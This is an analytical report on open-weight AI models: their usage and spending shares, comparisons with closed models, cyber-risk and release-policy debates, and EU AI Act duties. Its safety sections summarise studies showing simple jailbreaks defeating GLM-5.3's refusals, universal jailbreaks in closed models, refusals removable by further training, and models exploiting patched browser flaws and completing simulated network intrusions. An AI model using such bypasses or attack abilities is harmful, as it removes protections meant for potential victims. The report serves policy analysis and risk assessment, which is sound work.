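Use of open-weight models has grown fastest on gateways, services that let developers reach many companies' models through one connection. At Vercel, which hosts web applications, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin. It reached 62% on 22 August, a record at the time, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

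Open-weight models' share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that they processed 36% of tokens in July but received 8.6% of spending. Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers, so the true open-weight shares are higher. The spending share had been below 4% until June, and K3 and GLM-5.2 account for the whole increase. These two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, which suggests that customers have begun to use open-weight models for some of the more demanding work.

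The gateway OpenRouter has the longest record of open-model use. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models processed about 21% of its tokens and earned 4% of its revenue from May to September 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens and put the open-model share at about a third by late 2025. By mid-2026 the share was 69%, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. OpenRouter's users are mainly developers, more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States, and role-play is one of the most popular uses, so these figures are weak evidence of what large companies do.

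Databricks, whose customers are mostly established organisations, also runs a gateway. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The data come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

The share is lower again in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which draws on a survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Anthropic had 55% of API spending and OpenAI 31%. Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Chinese models accounted for 89% of companies' spending on open-weight models, and Kimi alone for 61%, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

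| Source | Whose use it covers | Date | Share of tokens or usage | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Developers on OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | Applications on Vercel's gateway | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Menlo Ventures | American companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Blake | Organisations on Databricks' gateway | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given |

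Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts businesses instead of tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of the Ramp customers who spent money on AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, later put the figure at 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. His *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* points out that these platforms also sell closed models, so the share of businesses using open ones may be lower. But Ramp's method probably misses companies that get open-weight models through a general cloud account.

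### Why gateways and spending surveys disagree

Most of the difference between open models' share of tokens and their share of spending comes from price. In Menlo's data, the average price per million tokens was about $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a 19% share of tokens would be 4% of spending, which is the share Menlo found.

Gateways also attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. Nagle and Yue note that companies with strict security requirements often buy directly from a closed developer. Subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT don't pass through a gateway either. These gaps make open-weight models look more popular than they are, but gateway data also omits companies that run the weights on their own machines.

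Token shares measure the volume of text better than the number of businesses that rely on a model, because a few heavy users can account for much of a gateway's traffic. In June, open-weight models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, make this concentration more likely because each one uses so many tokens.

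Another problem with surveys is that respondents may not know what kind of model they are using. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the organisations that answered the question couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

### Do businesses use open-weight models too little?

Nagle and Yue think that many customers overpay for closed models. In their data, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a science test, at 13% of the average price. After they controlled for price and benchmark scores, open models were still used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. For example, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users.

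One study estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open models that were available in the same week and were both stronger and cheaper. Switching would have cut average prices by about 70% and raised average benchmark scores. For the whole market in 2025, the median estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion a year.

That figure is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which had only about 1% of the market. Buyers could also have got some of the savings by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. And because the calculation compares prices per token, it may overstate the saving on the finished work, as the bug example shows.

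Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons that benchmarks don't capture, and they can't separate these from habit or ignorance. There is evidence for habit. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that only 11% of teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed provider in the past year. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that even on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, only 35.8% of applications used more than one model in a month.

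Vercel's data, however, are hard to explain by habit. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, and in July three-quarters of its larger teams moved at least a tenth of their usage between models. These teams were clearly paying attention to their choice, yet Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money, at 4.4 times the average price of other developers' tokens. The $24.8 billion is probably the value of everything that prices and benchmarks leave out, and only part of it is waste.

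### Running the weights or renting access

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least 12 chips just to hold the weights. In practice, it would probably use two servers with eight chips each. If each chip rents for a round $3 an hour, the two servers cost $1,152 a day. The same money would buy about 77 million output tokens from a host at K3's price of $15 per million, enough for 768 attempts at the bug fix above.

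A company that needs much less than this should rent access instead. Hosts also charge for input tokens, which lowers the break-even point, but a company that runs its own servers has to pay engineers to maintain them, which raises it. The servers cost the same when idle, and in VentureBeat's survey, 81% of organisations running AI in production said their AI chips were idle at least half the time.

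Smaller models are much easier to run. In September, Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single server 10 points below the overall leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single chip 23 points below. Either could be good enough for sorting documents or answering routine questions.

Customers who rent an open-weight model give up some control, but they can still benefit from competition between hosts. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, according to Nagle and Yue, while the five sources of Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price. K3's hardware needs and licence weaken competition between its hosts.

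### Data, stable versions and customisation

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. This can be decisive for a hospital or a defence supplier whose records must stay on site. The advantage largely disappears if the company rents access to the model from a hosting provider, because the provider receives the prompts, just as OpenAI or Anthropic would.

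Some organisations told Nagle and Yue they were worried that foreign agents could intercept their queries to a Chinese model even if they ran it locally. A weights file can't connect to the internet by itself, but an AI agent with network access can send data out, whichever country its model comes from. A model may also have flaws that ordinary tests don't reveal. A security review should therefore cover the model's behaviour, its permissions and the software around it. With downloaded weights, reviewers can be sure that the company will use the same model they tested.

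Customers of closed models have to adapt when a provider withdraws a version. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026. By then, OpenAI had already removed the model from ChatGPT, and its future on the API was uncertain. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model may have to repeat much of that work for the next.

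Access can also end without warning, as Fable 5's users found in June. When the model returned to Vercel's gateway about three weeks later, its daily volume soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, so many earlier customers had apparently moved to something else. Demand can also outgrow a provider's computing capacity, as in spring 2026, when VentureBeat reported frequent outages and usage limits at Anthropic.

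A host can also stop offering an open-weight model, but customers can look for another host or run the model themselves. They also have to decide when to upgrade, since an old version doesn't improve.

A smaller group of companies chooses open-weight models because they can customise them. Cursor and Cognition trained Kimi models further because a better coding model is central to what they sell. But Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those that did relied on an outside partner.

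### Reasons to choose a closed model

Large companies often prefer to buy a finished service. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. More than a third preferred closed models, mainly because of how quickly the models improve, a shortage of AI specialists in their own companies and, more surprisingly, data security. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024.

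The executives also said that the total cost of open and closed models was converging, and that closed models' greater capability justified any extra cost. The survey's sample wasn't random, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that ran it, invests in OpenAI. The survey also took place in January, before K3 and GLM-5.2 came out. Even so, a shortage of specialists is a good reason to buy a closed service even when an open-weight model is equally capable.

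Developers report similar difficulties. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common obstacles were computing costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and complex deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

Providers of closed models solve some of these problems for the customer. Their services usually come with an independent security audit, terms suitable for American health records and an option not to retain data. Some providers also indemnify customers, whereas open-weight licences normally offer no warranty. A company that hosts an open-weight model can offer support and similar promises, but the customer has to check what the contract covers.

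A closed model may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss. Staff at SemiAnalysis, for example, continued to prefer Fable to K3 for their own work. Where mistakes are expensive or an expert has to review every result, a slightly higher success rate can be worth far more than the cost of the tokens. A company drafting merger contracts would lose money by using a model that costs $4 less per draft if a lawyer had to spend an extra hour correcting each one.

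Businesses with easy tasks may not need an open-weight model to save money, because some closed models are also cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs about a sixth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs a sixteenth, but at such low prices the difference may not justify the work of changing suppliers. Kharazian reports that some companies have cut costs by making a standard model their default instead of a frontier one.

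### When the next version costs more

With either kind of model, the supplier may change its terms after a buyer has come to depend on it. A closed developer can raise prices or withdraw a model unless its contracts prevent it. A developer of open-weight models can put stricter terms on its next version, as Moonshot did with K3 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it cannot tighten the terms of a version it has already released under MIT.

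The consequences depend on the task. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort insurance claims can keep using it for years if the model already does the job well. But a company that sells a coding assistant will lose customers if its model falls behind, so it may have to accept the new licence, switch to another developer's model or pay for a closed one.

Companies can make such a change easier by connecting to models through a gateway, keeping their prompts simple and saving the set of past tasks they used to compare models. They can then test each new release in a day or two. Many companies already use several models. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, and 81% of the companies in the survey by Wang and colleagues used at least three model families. DoorDash's chief technology officer says the delivery company gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6.

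## Does lagging behind closed models make releasing weights safer?

Companies and criminals alike can keep using downloaded weights for as long as they like. One defence of open releases is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model can already find flaws in software, publishing a weaker model with the same ability seems to add little risk. The lag also gives defenders some months to use the best closed models to fix those flaws before anyone can download an equally strong model.

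A lag could make releasing weights safer because attackers would already have access to a stronger closed model and defenders would have had time to prepare. The first reason holds only if attackers can actually use the closed model for attacks, and the second only if the lag gives defenders enough time.

### Marginal risk

The first half is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by this measure. Some earlier work had shown, for example, that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Their framework has six steps:

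1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had left some of these steps incomplete. Those studies therefore hadn't shown that the releases increased risk, though this didn't prove that the releases were safe.

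Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. But they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open-weight image models made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of a particular person, and users could bypass the guardrails. Many of these models ran on a laptop, and they didn't have to be the best image models to do harm.

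The team gave cybersecurity a low rating because, in early 2024, it knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open-weight model to automate the search for security flaws. It also assumed that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

The same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, used marginal risk in a report to the president. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds each of the risks from closed models, other technologies, and weights that are already public. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting some later.

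Comparing each release with earlier ones makes sense for a single decision, but it can hide a large change across several releases. On ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2, modestly above GLM-5.2's 24.4. But GLM-5.3, released about ten weeks after GLM-5.2, scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. The NTIA also cautioned that distributing another unsafe system isn't wise just because others already exist.

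### Guarded and unguarded models

Researchers often switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when they compared American models with K3. This makes sense for measuring the capability gap, but the public can't normally use these versions. For marginal risk, the relevant comparison is with the closed model an attacker can get, with its safeguards on.

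Suppose a closed model would succeed in 80% of attacks, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts. An attacker using it would succeed 4% of the time. With a weaker open-weight model that has no safeguards and succeeds in 40% of attacks, the same attacker would succeed ten times as often. The open-weight model would give the attacker no advantage only if the closed model's safeguards blocked half of attempts or fewer.

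Tests have found much weaker safeguards on GLM models than on Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place.

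Fasano and colleagues published their work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, so outsiders should repeat the Claude half of the comparison. The other half is consistent with government tests of similar models. When AISI and CAISI evaluated K3, they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. According to The Next Web, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have planned attacks with AI, mostly using closed models. A badly guarded closed model reduces the marginal risk of an open release, because attackers already have an alternative. But its developer can later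 repair the safeguards, which would raise the marginal risk of weights already released.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw or repair the model, watch for misuse, screen requests and ban users, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people with the weights can often undo it easily.

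They can also make the model more capable with further training, so its test results on release day aren't an upper limit. For example, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card attributes all of the improvement to later training. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.2 solved 39. Z.ai needed skill and a lot of computing power for this, but any well-funded group could attempt something similar with GLM-5.2's public weights.

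A model with hundreds of billions of parameters usually runs in a commercial data centre, which offers a partial check on misuse. A company that sells model hosting knows which models its customers use and could screen their requests, but someone who rents only the chips and installs the weights themselves avoids that screening.

Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one, because a delay loses the developer some weeks of sales and goodwill, but a release is permanent. The NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release may appear only after its release.

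### Danger thresholds

Many of the dangers of releasing a model's weights depend on what the model can do, not on how far it lags behind closed models. A model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous to the hospital even if a closed model could do it faster. Open-weight models may even cross a dangerous threshold while falling further behind, if closed models improve more quickly.

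Kimi K3 comes close to being an example of a model whose lag makes releasing its weights safer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

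Yet K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. But an attacker can choose the weakest of many targets, so a success rate of one in ten still matters.

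### How far behind are open-weight models in cybersecurity?

AISI published its first estimate of the cyber gap in July 2026, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI later gave K3, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI matched each open-weight model with closed models that performed about equally well and counted the months between their release dates.

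| Open-weight model | Equal on short tasks | Lag | Equal on the network attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | None named; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network attack falls outside the four-to-seven-month range, but GLM-5.2 was the stronger model, so it is the one that matters to defenders.

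AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they appear. The estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

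A lower price partly makes up for a lag in ability. At July's prices, one full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reaches Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. It uses a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. These mostly measure how well a model constructs attacks from known flaws, so the index is less informative about finding new flaws, where GLM-5.3 is relatively stronger. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym,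 a test of finding flaws (84.5 to 83.6).

The two estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October, because they use different tests and probably count from different dates. AISI counted back from each open-weight model's release, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's figure as the distance from the present. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 52 days by then, so counting from their release would give a lag of roughly four to five months, close to AISI's result.

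A general estimate of the gap can't replace these specialised ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. The model was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity, where capability is more dangerous, than it was overall.

### Do defenders get enough time?

The lag protects people only if defenders find a flaw, repair it and get the repair onto users' machines before attackers have a comparable model. Defenders also need early access to the best closed model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out four and a half months after the announcement.

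Organisations with this kind of access may get more time to prepare than the published lag suggests. The lag estimates leave out unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release theirs, according to a post on GLM-5.3 in Interconnects. Defenders who can use those models during testing can start preparing earlier than those who have to wait for the public release.

Security fixes take time to reach users, and publishing a fix can draw attention to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, but finding flaws faster doesn't remove that delay.

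The time defenders need also varies by victim and by field. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. In biology, defenders might have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, which usually takes years. A six-month lag could be long enough for a browser maker but too short to help against a new biological virus.

The harm from open-weight models has so far been hard to measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that models like GLM-5.3 would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing a few weeks earlier that little seemed to have changed in the month after the weights came out. He had concluded that even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, attacks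 would have sped up but not changed in kind.

Serious flaws then came to light in widely used software, in a wave that people in the industry named "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of turbulence and expensive repairs. The wave doesn't settle the matter, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are using AI to find them, and nobody has shown how many of the attacks involved open-weight models. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so the absence of known misuse is weak evidence of safety.

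### Testing and safeguards before release

Testing only the version of a model that its developer trained is too lenient for an open release, because attackers can train the model further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained it further to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

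OpenAI compared gpt-oss both with a fixed danger level and with the alternatives already available to an attacker. But the result depends on how well the company brought out the model's dangerous capabilities, and a group with better methods in 2027 could bring out more from the same weights.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI filtered some text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI tested this approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, although they could use that information when it was in the prompt.

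Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity because pathogens are a fairly separate subject, whereas a model that can code well enough to repair a flaw has much of the knowledge needed to exploit one. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the largest gains were in exploiting them.

Z.ai used its two-week delay for a staged release, in which only selected security partners could fully test the model's hacking abilities, in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly delay releasing weights for safety reasons, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

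As safeguards, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are part of the weights. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own servers can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the refusals aren't very robust. The two weeks probably did more good by giving defenders early access than by making the released model safer.

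### The open letter and Amodei's reply

K3's launch in July 2026 led American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter defending open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 names, including Amazon.

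Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a 27 July post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals.

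| Issue | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry among developers, clouds and applications, and lower costs | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
| Safeguards | Outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open-weight models | Open weights may make safeguards harder to develop |
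| Testing | Protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" | All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should pass mandatory tests before release |

The two sides have similar views on competition. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and the signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Both sides agree that the government should use targeted measures against improper distillation.

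The signatories' best evidence on defence comes from Hugging Face, which is one of them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own test agents, after the safeguards on leading American models had stopped those models from helping. Although GLM-5.2 was weaker, it was more useful to Hugging Face because it did the work. Closed developers could fix this by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but a defender in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

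The case doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that open-weight models are safe because they lag behind closed ones. If the models are good enough for defenders who need "comparable capabilities", they are probably good enough to be worrying in attackers' hands too.

The main disagreement is about testing. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but copies of a model's weights would have spread before the harm occurred. Amodei wants to test whether each model is dangerous instead of assuming the same answer for all open-weight models. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be at risk too.

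Mandatory tests could also become a requirement that only large companies can meet. Sacks has called this regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei favours exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce the problem for everyone except companies trying to compete with the leading developers at the frontier.

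Both sides have a financial interest in their positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell the chips and hosting that open-weight models need. OpenAI has interests on both sides, and its president gave his warning about GLM-5.3 three weeks after the company signed.

### Licence terms and deliberate misuse

Kapoor and colleagues note that licence restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to disregard. A ransomware gang that already ignores criminal law will also ignore a licence that forbids hacking. Switching from a permissive licence to a use-restricted one therefore does little for security and makes the model less useful to honest businesses.

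Licence terms have more effect on companies that can be identified and have a reputation to protect. A licence could require model hosts to screen requests for signs of attacks, much as Z.ai reserves the right to review the largest hosts. Screening would deter people who rent the model through an ordinary account, but not anyone able to run the weights themselves.

### Four release policies

Unconditional release means publishing the weights as soon as the model is ready. This is a good policy for models well below any dangerous level, since users get the benefits sooner and tests would find little. For a model near the frontier, the policy's safety depends entirely on how far the model lags behind closed ones, and the developer learns whether that lag was long enough only after release.

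Testing both open and closed models would replace that guess with a measurement. The same danger threshold can apply to both, but the test procedure has to differ. Testers can assess a closed model with its safeguards on, because customers can't remove them. They need to assess an open-weight model with its safeguards off and after determined further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A closed model could then pass while an equally capable open-weight model failed, because of the difference in control rather than a bias against openness. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't yet cover open-weight models.

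Staged release lengthens the lag. A developer can start with security partners, then open a monitored API, and publish the weights last. At each stage, it can find problems while it can still stop the release. Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with a lag of four months or more, and with the weeks, months or sometimes years that the NTIA's report allows for serious research into a model's effects. It would make more sense to delay until a goal is met, such as fixing the worst flaws the model has found, than to set a fixed date. Staging can't help with a danger that defenders have no prospect of fixing.

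A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but gives up the benefits of private use, independent research and competition among hosts. Withholding also works only while other developers hold back or remain behind. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had already come so close to closed ones that nobody could confine strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is a good argument against withholding a model no stronger than those already public, but a poor one for releasing the next model, which may have abilities that attackers can't yet download.

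## Which duties under EU law depend on the licence or on fine-tuning?

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks, even if they release the weights under a permissive licence. For less powerful models, the licence affects how much documentation the developer must provide. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can take on some of the developer's duties, but only if the fine-tuning uses a great deal of computing power.

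These rules are in the AI Act, an EU law of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

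### Who has duties, and since when

The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a language model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations, which is typical for a model with about a billion parameters. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and first makes it available in the EU under its own name, even for free. If Z.ai uploads a model to Hugging Face, Z.ai is the provider, although it is a Chinese company and Hugging Face hosts the file. A business that only downloads and runs the model has none of the provider's duties, but it may have others, for example if it uses the model to screen job applicants.

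Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, including Llama 3.3 and the original Kimi K2.

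The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the changes don't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The wording of the open-source exemption is unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

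### What the open-source exemption covers

A developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners who have reserved their rights. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

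| Duty | Ordinary model | Model with the open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
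| Notification, risk testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation would. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities, its limitations and how to integrate it into other software. The two data duties still apply because an open release reveals little about the training data.

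The AI Act's criteria for open source are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition, so a model can qualify as open source under the Act without meeting that definition.

The Act treats finished AI systems separately. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions. The broadest covers systems under open licences, except those that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. Publishing a recruitment tool under the MIT licence therefore doesn't exempt it from the high-risk rules.

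### What the licence must allow

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or to redistribute the model only under the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users.

The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

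- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- a restriction that starts at a certain number of users, such as the need for a further licence;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

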